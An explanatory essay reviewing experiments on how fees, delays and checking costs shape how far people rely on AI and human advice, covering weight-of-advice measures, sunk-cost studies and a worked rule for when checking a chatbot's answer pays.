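# How cost and friction affect people's trust in AI advice

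## How people weigh advice, and what calibrated trust means

Research on advice-taking studies how people combine what others tell them with what they already think. Psychologists have measured this in the laboratory for about three decades, mostly with human advisers. A lawyer charges a fee and a friend has limited patience, but a chatbot will answer most questions immediately, at any hour, and often for free. This raises the questions of whether people weigh advice less carefully when getting it takes so little money or effort, and whether designers can help by restoring some friction through delays, limits or extra steps.

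Take someone who has £100,000 to invest and wants to know how much of it should go into shares. One option is a financial adviser, who charges a fee, has no free appointment until next week and wants to see some bank statements first. The other is a free chatbot, which produces an answer in seconds. The two answers may well differ. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the language models in a test by its business school recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility to show for it. Investors who used general-purpose AI could miss out on up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 they put in. (The human advisers' fees erased much of their advantage, so the paid route is less of a bargain than it first looks.)

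Four kinds of cost are involved here. The price is the fee. The access cost is the effort or time it takes to get advice, apart from its price, which here means finding an adviser and digging out the bank statements. The third is the wait. The checking cost is the effort or time it takes to find out whether the advice is right. The chatbot reduces the first three to almost nothing. It reduces the checking cost much less, because working out whether 40% in shares is too little takes about the same knowledge of markets, whoever suggested the figure.

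Each kind of cost or friction could affect judgment differently. A fee might make people take advice more seriously, perhaps because they read it as a sign of quality. The effort of getting advice affects which questions people ask at all. A week's wait gives people time to form their own view, and they may not check an answer if checking it is laborious. These are only hypotheses so far, and testing them requires a way to measure how much a piece of advice changes a person's judgment.

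### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, first makes a numerical estimate alone, say of the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and has a chance to revise. Sometimes the experimenters pay for accuracy. The adviser can be one person, a group or an algorithm, and does not have to argue for the number. From the three figures the experimenter calculates the weight of advice:

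weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose the judge first guesses 400 km, the adviser suggests 600 km, and the judge settles on 460 km. The judge has moved 60 km out of a possible 200, so the weight of advice is 60/200 = 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. (The measure has its quirks. It has no value when the advice happens to equal the first estimate, and the bars in the formula hide the direction of the move, so that a judge who retreats from the advice to 340 km also scores 0.3.)

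How far *should* the judge have moved? If judge and adviser know equally much, and their errors are independent, the best policy is to go halfway. The reason is that errors partly cancel. Say the true distance is 520 km. The judge was 120 km too low and the adviser 80 km too high, but their average, 500 km, is only 20 km out. Two people will often err on the same side, of course, and then the average does no better than the luckier of the two. Over many questions it still wins. Let each person's estimates scatter around the truth with variance σ², the average squared error. A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice then has variance

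(1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

which is smallest at w = 0.5, where it comes to half of σ². At w = 0.3 it is 0.58σ², so a judge who moves only 30% of the way already has more than four-fifths of the available benefit.

The rule assumes that the judge and the adviser are equally knowledgeable. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the best weight rises to 0.8, and if the adviser is hopeless, it falls towards 0. The correct weight of advice therefore depends on both the judge and the adviser.

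*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. This information about the adviser was the only unique predictor of how far people moved. Their age, gender and culture (how individualist it was) made no difference. With neutral advisers, though, people moved further on subjective or uncertain matters, such as stock forecasts, than on questions with one correct answer.

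People generally give advice a weight below 0.5, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation, which Bailey and colleagues discuss, is that people can see their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's.

These numbers fall in a narrow range. People still moved a third of the way toward advice when its description suggested it was poor, and no more than halfway when the description suggested it was good, even though the best weight for a much better-informed adviser is well over half. People were responding to how the advice was described, and Bailey and colleagues point out that the benefits of averaging may disappear if people take accurate advice to be poor, or give too much weight to inaccurate advice that they take to be good. The price of AI advice could affect how good people think it is in the same way a description does.

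### Trust and reliance

The weight of advice measures reliance rather than trust. Reliance is acting on advice, whatever one says or feels about its source. Trust is the belief or feeling that a source can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that research on AI-assisted decisions has mainly used measures of trust, which are a poor guide to whether people rely on a system when they should. People may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them.

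*Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes three experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's in London. More than 1,250 people took part, with real money at stake. They first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then looked at investment options, made a provisional decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the sum they invested. Even so, in all three experiments the AI's advice moved people about as much as the human's. In the one experiment that looked at trust separately, people who trusted AI less were keener to choose a human adviser but were no less susceptible to the AI's recommendations.

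Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with a particular recommendation, and that the dislike fades if the advice looks useful. That seems plausible, though the preference may also have been weak to begin with. Musso's (2023) poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two similar investment experiments. On a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (a strong preference for a human one), the 138 participants in the first experiment averaged 56.78, not far from indifference. Their average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers, and the second experiment, with 578 people, replicated the results. However, people with *strong* preferences did follow their preferred kind of adviser more. So a preference for human advisers seems to have little effect on what people do with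 AI advice unless it is strong.

Other studies disagree about whether people or AI are more persuasive. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found human advice significantly less effective than a chatbot's at steering people between two investment funds. But the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". The format of the advice may explain part of the disagreement, since people may respond differently to a chatbot that can argue for its advice in conversation than to a bare recommendation. The safer, narrower lesson from the City St George's research is that a questionnaire about AI in general does not show what a person will do with a specific piece of AI advice.

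We cannot tell from a weight of 0.43 whether people relied on the AI too much or too little, because Musso and Kappes did not test whether the recommendations were accurate or profitable.

In the fund experiment, one of the two funds was always cheaper overall, whatever the level of contribution (University of Bayreuth, 2026), so participants earned more if they chose it. Some decided alone, and others had an adviser that the researchers had set to promote either the better fund or the worse one. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose correctly rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the room for movement up or down depends on how many people would have chosen correctly unaided. Greubel and colleagues also presented the chatbot to some participants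 as the bank's own and disclosed its interest, but this did not reduce its influence. Many people followed the chatbot to the worse fund even though they could in principle have worked out which one was cheaper.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Calibration is the match between how far people rely on advice and how often it is right. To see where it fails, it helps to count right and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Here is an invented case, in which an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them:

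| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | 72 | 8 (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong (20) | 16 (overreliance) | 4 |

On yes-or-no questions, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so this person gets 72 + 4 = 76 questions right. Accepting everything without reading it would have given a better score, 80, but they would also have accepted all 20 wrong answers. Blind acceptance can score well if the adviser is good, and Raees and Papangelis similarly argue that users who go along with a highly accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it.

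Accepting advice as often as the adviser is right does not solve the problem. Suppose a person knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and so accepts 80% of its advice, picked at random. Out of 100 answers, this person accepts 64 right and 16 wrong ones, rejects 16 right and 4 wrong ones, and ends up with 68 correct, the worst score so far. Calibrated trust is useful only if it works case by case, so that people rely more on advice that is more likely to be right, and this requires some ability to tell the cases apart.

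Now suppose a designer is worried about the 16 accepted errors and adds a step that puts people off the AI generally, so that they accept a quarter less of its advice, right and wrong alike. Compare that with a step that helps people catch half of the errors they used to accept and changes nothing else:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
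|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added step | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| A quarter less acceptance of everything | 54 | 26 | 12 | 8 | 62 |
| Half of the accepted errors caught | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

Both steps reduce overreliance. A study that counted only accepted errors would call both of them a success, and would miss that the first more than tripled underreliance, from 8 to 26. In general, a uniform cut in acceptance changes the number of correct decisions by the size of the cut times the difference between wrong and right advice accepted: here, a quarter of (16 − 72), or −14. So on this count it pays only if people were accepting more wrong advice than right. (The count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer can empty a bank account and rejecting a right one wastes ten minutes, the blunt step may still be the better choice.)

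### Kinds of friction

Both of those steps are friction, meaning a step, delay or limit that someone adds on purpose to slow the use of a system. Designers normally try to remove it. Zeya Chen and Ruth Schmidt, who proposed a model of "positive friction" for AI in 2024, describe settings where it does some good. A deliberate delay can give people time to reflect, an obstacle can keep them from acting on habit or bias, and a less direct route can lead them to things they were not looking for. Chen and Schmidt want designers to use the model to describe existing friction, diagnose where it is missing and invent new forms.

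The main kinds of cost and friction in advice are easiest to sort by where they fall in the judge-advisor sequence. A price or a cap on the number of questions comes before the request. A wait comes between the request and the answer. Cognitive forcing in its most common form, where people must give their own judgment before they see the AI's, also comes at this point. A designer can add friction to the answer itself by holding back part of the text or marking the doubtful passages. A confirmation step comes after the answer, when the user must approve an action before it goes ahead.

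The judge-advisor experiment has built-in friction. Weight of advice can't be calculated without a first estimate, so every participant has to think before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a similar sequential procedure. People who type a question into a chatbot have rarely written down an answer first. Figures such as 0.43 may well understate how far people follow AI advice in ordinary use, because the participants had already done some of the thinking that friction is supposed to prompt.

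The same review gives a rough idea of how often attempts to improve reliance succeed. Raees and Papangelis sorted the studies by how their various interventions affected people's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They counted seven with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect.

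## Whether people follow advice more when they have paid for it

Of the four costs of advice, price is the easiest to change. An AI company can charge by the question, by the month or not at all, and its choice could affect how much weight people give the answers. There are three main reasons to expect people to follow advice more closely when they have paid for it.

People may follow advice more when they have paid for it because of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to use something more because of money already spent on it. A client who has paid a financial adviser £300 may follow the recommendation because ignoring it would feel like throwing away £300, even though the money is gone either way. People may also read price as a sign of quality, and assume that an adviser who charges £300 knows something that a free one does not. Alternatively, paying clients may follow advice more because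 of selection, not because of the fee. People who doubt their own judgment or think highly of advisers are more likely both to buy advice and to follow it.

These explanations have different consequences for calibration. The sunk cost effect would make people follow good and bad advice alike. Reading price as a sign of quality would help them if dearer advice tends to be better, and mislead them if it does not. If it is all selection, a fee would only reduce the number of people who ask. An experimenter can tell the three apart by arranging situations in which they lead to different results:

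| | Everyone has to pay, and knows the advice is no better than free advice | A buyer unexpectedly gets the advice free | Someone else pays the adviser more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost effect | Reliance rises | Reliance falls back | No change |
| Price as a sign of quality | No change | Reliance stays high | Reliance rises |
| Selection | No change | Reliance stays high | No change |

### Gino's three experiments

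Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked 73 students to estimate the years of events in American history, such as the Cuban missile crisis. They answered 15 questions alone, then answered them again with the option of seeing advice, and repeated this with 15 new questions. Advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other, and the order varied between participants. The advice on each question was another student's answer, which Gino had picked at random from an earlier pool, and participants knew this. They earned 40 cents for each answer within ten years of the true date.

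At that rate, the $4 advice covered its price only if it corrected at least ten of a student's 15 answers. Still, 41 of the 73 students bought it, while 69 took the free advice. The average weight of advice was 0.72 when they had paid and 0.46 when they had not.

Selection could explain this gap, because the people who refused to pay appear only in the free average. Gino therefore looked at the buyers alone. When they got advice free, they gave it a weight of 0.40 or 0.42, depending on the order, slightly less than the average for everyone. If buyers were simply people who like advice, we would expect them to give it more weight than average.

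In the second experiment, participants could not choose whether to pay for advice. All 88 received both free and paid advice, and Gino deducted $4 from their earnings for the paid set. They gave paid advice a weight of 0.62 and free advice a weight of 0.42.

The third experiment examined why people give more weight to advice they have paid for. Gino asked 168 new participants whether they wanted advice on ten questions, knowing that a coin toss would decide whether they paid for it. Half were offered a price of $1 and half a price of $2, and 80 people accepted. Those who paid and those who got the advice free had agreed to the same terms at the same price, so neither selection nor a belief that expensive advice is better should make the two groups differ. Those who paid still gave the advice more weight (0.51 against 0.38 at $1, and 0.65 against 0.47 at $2). This is the paper's best evidence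 for the sunk cost effect.

Gino also points out that people who paid $2 gave the advice more weight than people who paid $1, as one would expect if a larger loss has a stronger effect. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who had risked $2 and then got the advice free also gave it more weight than those who had risked $1 and got it free (0.47 against 0.38). So 0.09 of the 0.14 gap between the two groups of payers also appears among people who paid nothing. Only the remaining 0.05 could be due to paying the extra dollar, and the corresponding statistical test was nowhere near significant.

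Gino had people rate the accuracy of each piece of advice from 1 to 7 to check whether they took the price as a sign of quality. The ratings had almost no correlation with the weight of advice (r = 0.02), which Gino counts against that explanation. But we would expect people to rely more on advice they think is accurate, whatever they paid, and they did in the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled. Gino's ratings may therefore just be a poor measure of what people believed.

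### Did paying make the estimates better?

Participants and advisers came from the same kind of student population and knew equally much on average, so the best weight was about 0.5. The variance formula given earlier shows roughly what the extra reliance did to accuracy (an unaided estimate would score 1):

| Experiment | Weight, free | Weight, paid | Squared error, free | Squared error, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
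| $4, optional | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.503 | 0.597 |
| $4, compulsory | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.513 | 0.529 |
| $1, coin toss | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| $2, coin toss | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.502 | 0.545 |

(The calculation treats everyone as if they used the average weight on every question, and assumes that the errors of judge and adviser are independent. It understates the error wherever people varied, but the comparison between columns is still useful.)

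Only the $1 fee led people to give the advice the right weight, which was a half. In the other three cases, they already gave free advice close to half the weight, and paying led them to give it more than half. In the first experiment, this raised their squared error by almost a fifth, and they had also paid $4 for the advice.

Gino's participants were unusually receptive to free advice, though. Bailey and colleagues' average for neutral advisers is 0.37. Someone who starts there and moves up by 0.2 ends at 0.57, which is a small improvement. So a fee can correct underreliance, but only if people are too stubborn and the fee happens to be about the right size for them. The mechanism doesn't make them follow a good adviser more than a bad one.

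### How much weight the paper can bear

Gino's main tests use questions, not people, as the unit of analysis. For each of the 30 questions, Gino averaged the weight of advice over all participants, then compared the 30 averages for paid advice with the 30 for free advice. The differences were highly significant (t = 11.82 in the first experiment), but averaging hides how much people differ from one another, which is the variation that matters for predicting what new people will do. Gino's tests with people as the unit gave a more modest p = 0.014 in each of the first two experiments. Their degrees of freedom imply that only about 10 of the 41 buyers and 20 of the 88 participants were included, presumably because anyone with an undefined weight on a single question dropped out. A model that used 1,520 separate answers and allowed for differences between participants put the effect of paying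 at 0.25 in the first experiment. The effect therefore appears with either unit, but the extreme significance levels depend on using questions.

There is also a question about the author. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, GBH News reported, after an internal investigation had concluded that she manipulated data in at least four studies. Gino denies any misconduct. Those findings concern other papers and do not show that anything is wrong with the data from 2008. But Gino was the paper's only author, so no co-author can vouch for the data, and she has not written anything for the paper's page on Many Co-Authors, a site that documents where the data behind published papers came from. (Her silence there is not evidence either way.)

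Gino describes two earlier studies, by Sniezek and colleagues (2004) and Patt and colleagues (2006), in which people also relied more on expert advice when they had committed money to it beforehand. Because the advisers were experts, participants could have taken the payment as a sign that the advice was valuable. The studies therefore support the claim that paying for advice raises reliance on it, but they don't show that sunk costs are the reason.

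### The sunk cost effect on trial

Psychologists widely accept the sunk cost effect, but economists have often failed to find it in field experiments. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) offers a possible reason. Most of these experiments gave some buyers a discount, on mosquito nets for example, and then checked whether people who had paid the full price used the product more. In the paper's model, offering a discount is the wrong way to test for the effect.

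Take a person who pays a price p for something and then decides how long, t, to use it. Using it brings a benefit f(t) and costs effort c(t). A textbook consumer maximises

f(t) − p − c(t)

The price is the same whatever t is, so it drops out, and the person stops when another minute costs as much as it brings in. Now suppose the person keeps a mental account of the purchase. They set the benefit against the price, compare the balance with some target R, and mind falling short more than they enjoy doing better. They maximise v(f(t) − p) − c(t), where

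v(x) = x − R if x is at least R, and λ(x − R) if x is below R, with λ greater than 1

In an example with invented numbers, each minute of use is worth £1, the effort of t minutes is valued at £t²/20, the target is to break even (R = 0), and shortfalls count double (λ = 2). The textbook consumer stops after 10 minutes, whatever the price. The mental accountant also stops then if the price was £4 or £9, because 10 minutes of use covers it. At £15, stopping then would leave a shortfall of £5, so the accountant continues to 15 minutes. At £25, they stop at 20 minutes, still £5 short, because the effort of another minute would outweigh even its doubled value. The price therefore affects how long the accountant continues only when it is between £10 and £20.

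The model is about how long people use a thing, so applying it to advice is a matter of interpretation. Still, Gino's $4 fee was more than most people could hope to earn back from the advice, so the model would predict an effect there. By the same logic, once a cheap AI subscription has saved its owner a day's work, having paid for it should no longer make them more likely to follow its advice.

In the online test of the model, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a tedious task, counting zeros in a sequence of digits. They knew that the ticket might cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned the actual price only after buying it. This rules out both rival explanations, because everyone had agreed to the same terms and a price set by lottery carries no information about quality. A $2 higher price kept people at the task 1.1 minutes longer, on an average of 13.8 minutes. The effect was 0.09 standard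 deviations, with a one-sided p-value of 0.054 (0.044 after adjusting for demographics). The researchers could not confirm the distinctive part of their theory, that losses matter more than gains.

If the effect is real, it is small. Finding even a hint of it took a very large sample, whereas Gino reports a clear difference from $1 among 44 people. The tasks differ and the effects are not on the same scale, so the large-sample result doesn't refute Gino's. But it makes an increase of 0.2 in the weight of advice look high for sunk cost alone.

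The second test by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues examined the effect of spending time. Across 11,328 videos, they used a browser extension to let YouTube users skip the advertisement before a video immediately, after the usual 5 seconds or after 10. Users in the 10-second condition spent 6.8 seconds longer on advertisements than those who could skip immediately. If they had treated this time as an investment, they should have watched more of the video, but on average they did not. The share who left before the video began was also 5.2 percentage points higher. A designer who adds a delay to an AI system to make people value the answer more may likewise find that some of them leave before it appears.

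Most friction takes time, so it matters whether people treat lost time like lost money. Soman argued in 2001 that they do not, because they find it harder to keep accounts of time. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 Americans, with mixed results. It was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the data were collected. When participants imagined having tickets for two shows, one of which they had spent more on, they responded differently depending on whether they had spent money or time. Soman had found the same, but the difference was smaller this time (0.38 against 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). When participants imagined choosing between projects, a past investment of time swayed them (0.32) at least as much as one of money (0.23), whereas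 in Soman's data time had made almost no difference (0.02). Soman had also found that teaching people to think about time as economists do strengthened the effect, but the new study did not find this. The results suggest that time can act as a sunk cost, at least when people only imagine losing it.

### Expensive advisers and willing buyers

A high fee can also make people less willing to follow an adviser. In *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018), 1,503 people guessed coin tosses and answered questions from an intelligence test. Each person could then submit either their own answers or those of another participant, and knew which set gave the better chance of a bonus. They turned down the better answers about a quarter of the time. When the other participant had received $100 for taking part rather than 50 cents, people were 5.5 percentage points less likely to accept good advice.

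The $100 apparently mattered because it caused resentment. The people deciding did not pay it, so it was not a sunk cost for them, and they already knew how good the advice was, so it gave them no new information about quality. When pay was equal, more envious people were more willing to use a better performer's answers, but the $100 eliminated this tendency. An AI system earns no salary that a user could envy, so this drawback of expensive advice may apply only to human advisers.

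Ronayne and Sgroi also measured how prone each person was to the sunk cost fallacy. The people most prone to it followed good advice 16 to 21 percentage points less often than the least prone, probably because they had put effort into their own answers and did not want to waste it. Sunk costs can therefore make people more likely to follow advice they have paid for, but also more likely to stick with an answer they have already worked on.

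Selection requires that people who buy advice think it is better, or at least expect to need it more. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) found little sign that buyers thought the advice was better. Their 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of 10, of which 6 or 7 were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. Participants received one round of advice free and then decided whether to buy more from the same adviser.

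The free advice was evidence of the adviser's quality. If 7 of the 10 balls are green, a perfect adviser says "blue" 30% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. Hearing "blue" therefore lowers the probability that the adviser is perfect from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The adviser's next piece of advice will be right with probability 0.375 + 0.625/2, or about 0.69. That is slightly worse than guessing green, so the advice is no longer worth buying at any price. If the free advice is "green", the next piece will be right with probability 0.79, and it is worth more than it costs.

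Participants bought advice equally often in both cases. Between 22% and 34% always bought it or never did, and the others tended to repeat their choice from the previous round if their guess had been right. About half never revised their opinion of the adviser. Yet those who bought advice followed it at a very high rate. If this is typical, the fact that paying customers follow advice closely does not show that they have judged it to be good.

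### What people pay for AI advice, and what they do with it

Most experiments on algorithmic advice have given it away for free, but Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold it in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*. They showed 311 students at the University of Osaka ten graphs of share prices, each covering a year, and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one for every percentage point of error. The students could then buy advice and forecast the same ten prices again. One group could buy the forecasts of a machine-learning algorithm, another the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third the average forecast of 233 students.

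The sale used a method that economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. Participants stated the most they would pay for a piece of advice, from 0 to 10 points, and for each graph the computer drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the stated maximum, they paid the price and got the advice. Otherwise they got no advice and paid nothing. Since the stated maximum does not affect the price, people have no reason to understate it. The results of the first round of forecasts were as follows:

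| | Algorithm | Analysts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to pay (points) | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Shift rate (weight of advice) | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Gain in accuracy with advice (points) | 0.07 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Gain after paying for the advice (points) | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Highest willingness to pay that would have broken even | 0 | 1.94 | 1.11 |

The students paid most for the algorithm's advice, although it helped them least. They moved about 80% of the way to its forecast, even though students who did not get its advice improved by 0.5 points just from a second attempt. The average of their peers' forecasts improved their own the most, but it was the advice they thought least of. They were willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice than for the analysts', though this difference was only marginally significant, and clearly more for either than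 for their peers'.

Within each group, participants who were willing to pay more did not rely on the advice more once they had it. This counts against selection, at least in its simple form. The method of sale also allows a test of sunk costs, because two people with the same maximum can pay very different prices by chance. If the payment itself created pressure to use the advice, those who drew a high price should have moved further, but they did not. With willingness to pay held constant, each extra point on the price was associated with a change of at most 0.005 in the shift rate, up or down, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

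This result is limited evidence, partly because the stakes were small. A point was worth 6 yen, about four US cents, and counted only if the computer later picked that part of the experiment for payment. Everyone in the comparison had also paid something, so the result does not show what happens when advice goes from free to paid.

Seeing their results after the first round of forecasts did not stop the students from overpaying again in a second round with new graphs, especially for the algorithm. Hanaki and colleagues then ran an experiment with 201 participants and 20 rounds. After every round, participants learned how accurate the advice had been and what they had gained or lost by buying it, or would have if they had bought it. This time they first had to earn the points they would spend.

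Initial willingness to pay was lower than before, at 3.03 for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts among participants who read the same descriptions of the advisers as in the first experiment. It fell over the rounds, but buyers still lost points on average in the last ten. By then, the algorithm's advice no longer improved forecasts significantly, partly because people's own first forecasts had become better. Although buyers were told exactly what each purchase had cost them, they adjusted their bids for the algorithm when its advice had made them more accurate, but not in response to what they had gained after subtracting the price.

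Reliance also differed in the second experiment. People moved about 60% of the way to the algorithm's forecast and 70% to 77% of the way to the analysts'. Unlike in the first experiment, people who were willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice followed it more. Their shift rate was 0.03 to 0.06 higher for each extra point of willingness to pay. There was no such link for the analysts. Selection may therefore explain some of the reliance on paid AI advice, but the two experiments conflict on this, and neither shows a large selection effect for human experts.

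*Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) found a similar premium for a chatbot. In the experiment, 158 students in Japan estimated what proportion of a news article an AI had written. Before each half, they bid up to 500 yen for help from either a detector based on ChatGPT or a conversation with another participant. The first bids averaged just over 200 yen for the detector and about 100 yen for the conversation. The gap widened after the students saw how much the help had improved their answers in the first half.

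The detector was no more useful than the conversation. People improved less on their first answers with either kind of help than when they reread the article. Buyers lost money on average in all the groups, and lost more on the AI. The detector ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its accuracy is mostly of historical interest, but the bids are still relevant. People offered twice as much for AI help before they had any evidence that it worked, and kept doing so when the evidence was poor.

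### Free, metered and subscription AI

In both experiments, people were willing to pay for AI advice because they thought highly of AI, and having to pay did not correct that opinion. They held back somewhat, since most bids were well below the maximum. But they bid less for advice from human peers than for AI advice, even though the peers were at least as helpful.

Making AI advice free removes whatever filter a price provides. Consumer researchers also describe a zero-price effect, in which demand for a product jumps when its price falls from a small amount to nothing, by more than the saving would explain. That effect concerns whether people take something, and may not extend to how much they rely on it afterwards. Gino's coin-toss experiment provides some evidence that it doesn't. The weight of advice rose by 0.13 between free advice and advice for $1, and by a similar 0.14 between $1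 and $2.

The form of the charge may matter as much as its size. A subscriber pays once, and each further answer is then free. If the mental-accounting model is right, subscribers who feel they have not yet had their money's worth will use the system more, perhaps for questions it is bad at, and will stop caring about the fee once they have broken even. A user who pays per question has a reason to ask fewer questions and a small sunk cost attached to every answer. There is little evidence against which to check these predictions. Hanaki and colleagues single out one earlier study related to the cost of automated advice, by Sutherland, Harteveld and Young in 2016, and Fu and Hanaki describe the experimental evidence on how people value paywalled or metered AI as limited. Their own two experiments had no group that received the same AI advice free, so they cannot show whether the students would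 have followed it any less if it had been free.

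## How free and instant answers change the decision to check

Checking a piece of advice pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than the cost of the check. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the checking cost. A check then pays if

p × q × L > c

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a cheap ticket is valid on an evening train, and the chatbot gets such questions wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1). A check would catch the mistake four times in five (q = 0.8), and the fine for an invalid ticket is $20 (L). A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $20 = $1.60. If the traveller values an hour at $15, spending two minutes looking up the ticket rules costs $0.50 and is worth doing. Spending 20 minutes on hold to the railway company costs $5, so the traveller does better to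 rely on the chatbot's answer. The break-even point is a little over six minutes.

The rule for deciding whether to check doesn't include the price of the advice or how quickly it came. The traveller has already paid for the answer or got it free, and checking won't change that. The same answer would be just as worth checking if it came from a consultant who charges $300, unless the fee is a sign that the consultant makes fewer mistakes.

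An average error rate is not enough to apply the rule well. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time about main lines and 40% of the time about rural branches. A check is worth $0.32 in the one case and $6.40 in the other, so the traveller should skip even the two-minute lookup for a main line, but sit through the telephone queue for a rural one. (The rule is a simplification. It ignores the chance that a check talks the traveller out of good advice, and it counts only the saving on this one ticket, although a check also teaches the traveller how far to believe the chatbot next time.)

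### How cheap access could still matter

Cheap access can change how often people check answers by changing what they ask about. Someone who pays $10 a question will not ask about a $5 decision, but may well ask if the answer is free. With the same p and q, checking that answer is worth only $0.40, which is less than the value of two minutes of their time. As they ask more small questions, they will check a smaller share of the answers, although they are no more careless than before. Errors in 200 such answers a year would cost an expected $100, but checking them all would take another $100 worth of time and save only $80.

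Less checking is therefore a mistake only if people stop checking answers that are worth checking. Free, instant answers might lead to this if people no longer form their own view first. A traveller who vaguely remembers that cheap tickets are not valid before seven will be suspicious if a chatbot says otherwise. One who hasn't thought about it has no particular reason to check that answer. Checking may also seem like more effort when the answer was free and instant, since ten minutes feels short after a week's wait for an appointment but long after a five-second wait. This contrast effect is a conjecture, and none of the experiments below tests it.

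### More questions, and more personal ones

People ask AI about very small matters. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people, using tasks that take less than five minutes without help, some as trivial as adding 27 and 56. In the first experiment, participants could choose whether to use a chatbot, and they used it on 38% of the easier tasks. A separate group, asked what they would prefer, chose AI for only 20%.

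One reason may be that people overestimate how much time AI saves. They expected it to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, which is too little to distinguish from zero. On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI than without it. Using AI also led people to use it more. People whom Yu and colleagues had required to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had started without it. So when a chatbot is easy to reach, people ask it questions that hardly need asking, and most of the answers will not be worth checking.

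People also ask AI about large personal matters. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for a model to interpret a personal situation, pass judgment on it, make a decision or compose a personal message. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is such a request, but asking what might make criticism fair is not, because the user still makes the judgment. Fifty-two Americans donated 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of requests that handed over the judgment rose steadily over that time (the correlation with time was 0.80). Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent type of request, and 23 said they used AI more than they would like.

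This is a change in share, so it does not prove that people ask more personal questions in total. We also can't attribute it to cheap access, since chatbots were already cheap and instant in 2022 and the models have improved a great deal since. Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, so the donors were not typical users.

Still, asking chatbots for advice on personal decisions seems fairly common. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants reported doing so at least a few times a week. This may be partly because asking a person can feel awkward. After a week of seeking advice from chatbots, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than friends, acquaintances or experts.

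The checking rule doesn't help much with personal questions. The loss can be enormous, but nobody can look up whether to leave a job or a marriage, so q is close to zero. People can still refuse to be swayed, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

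### Mazes with cheap and expensive checks

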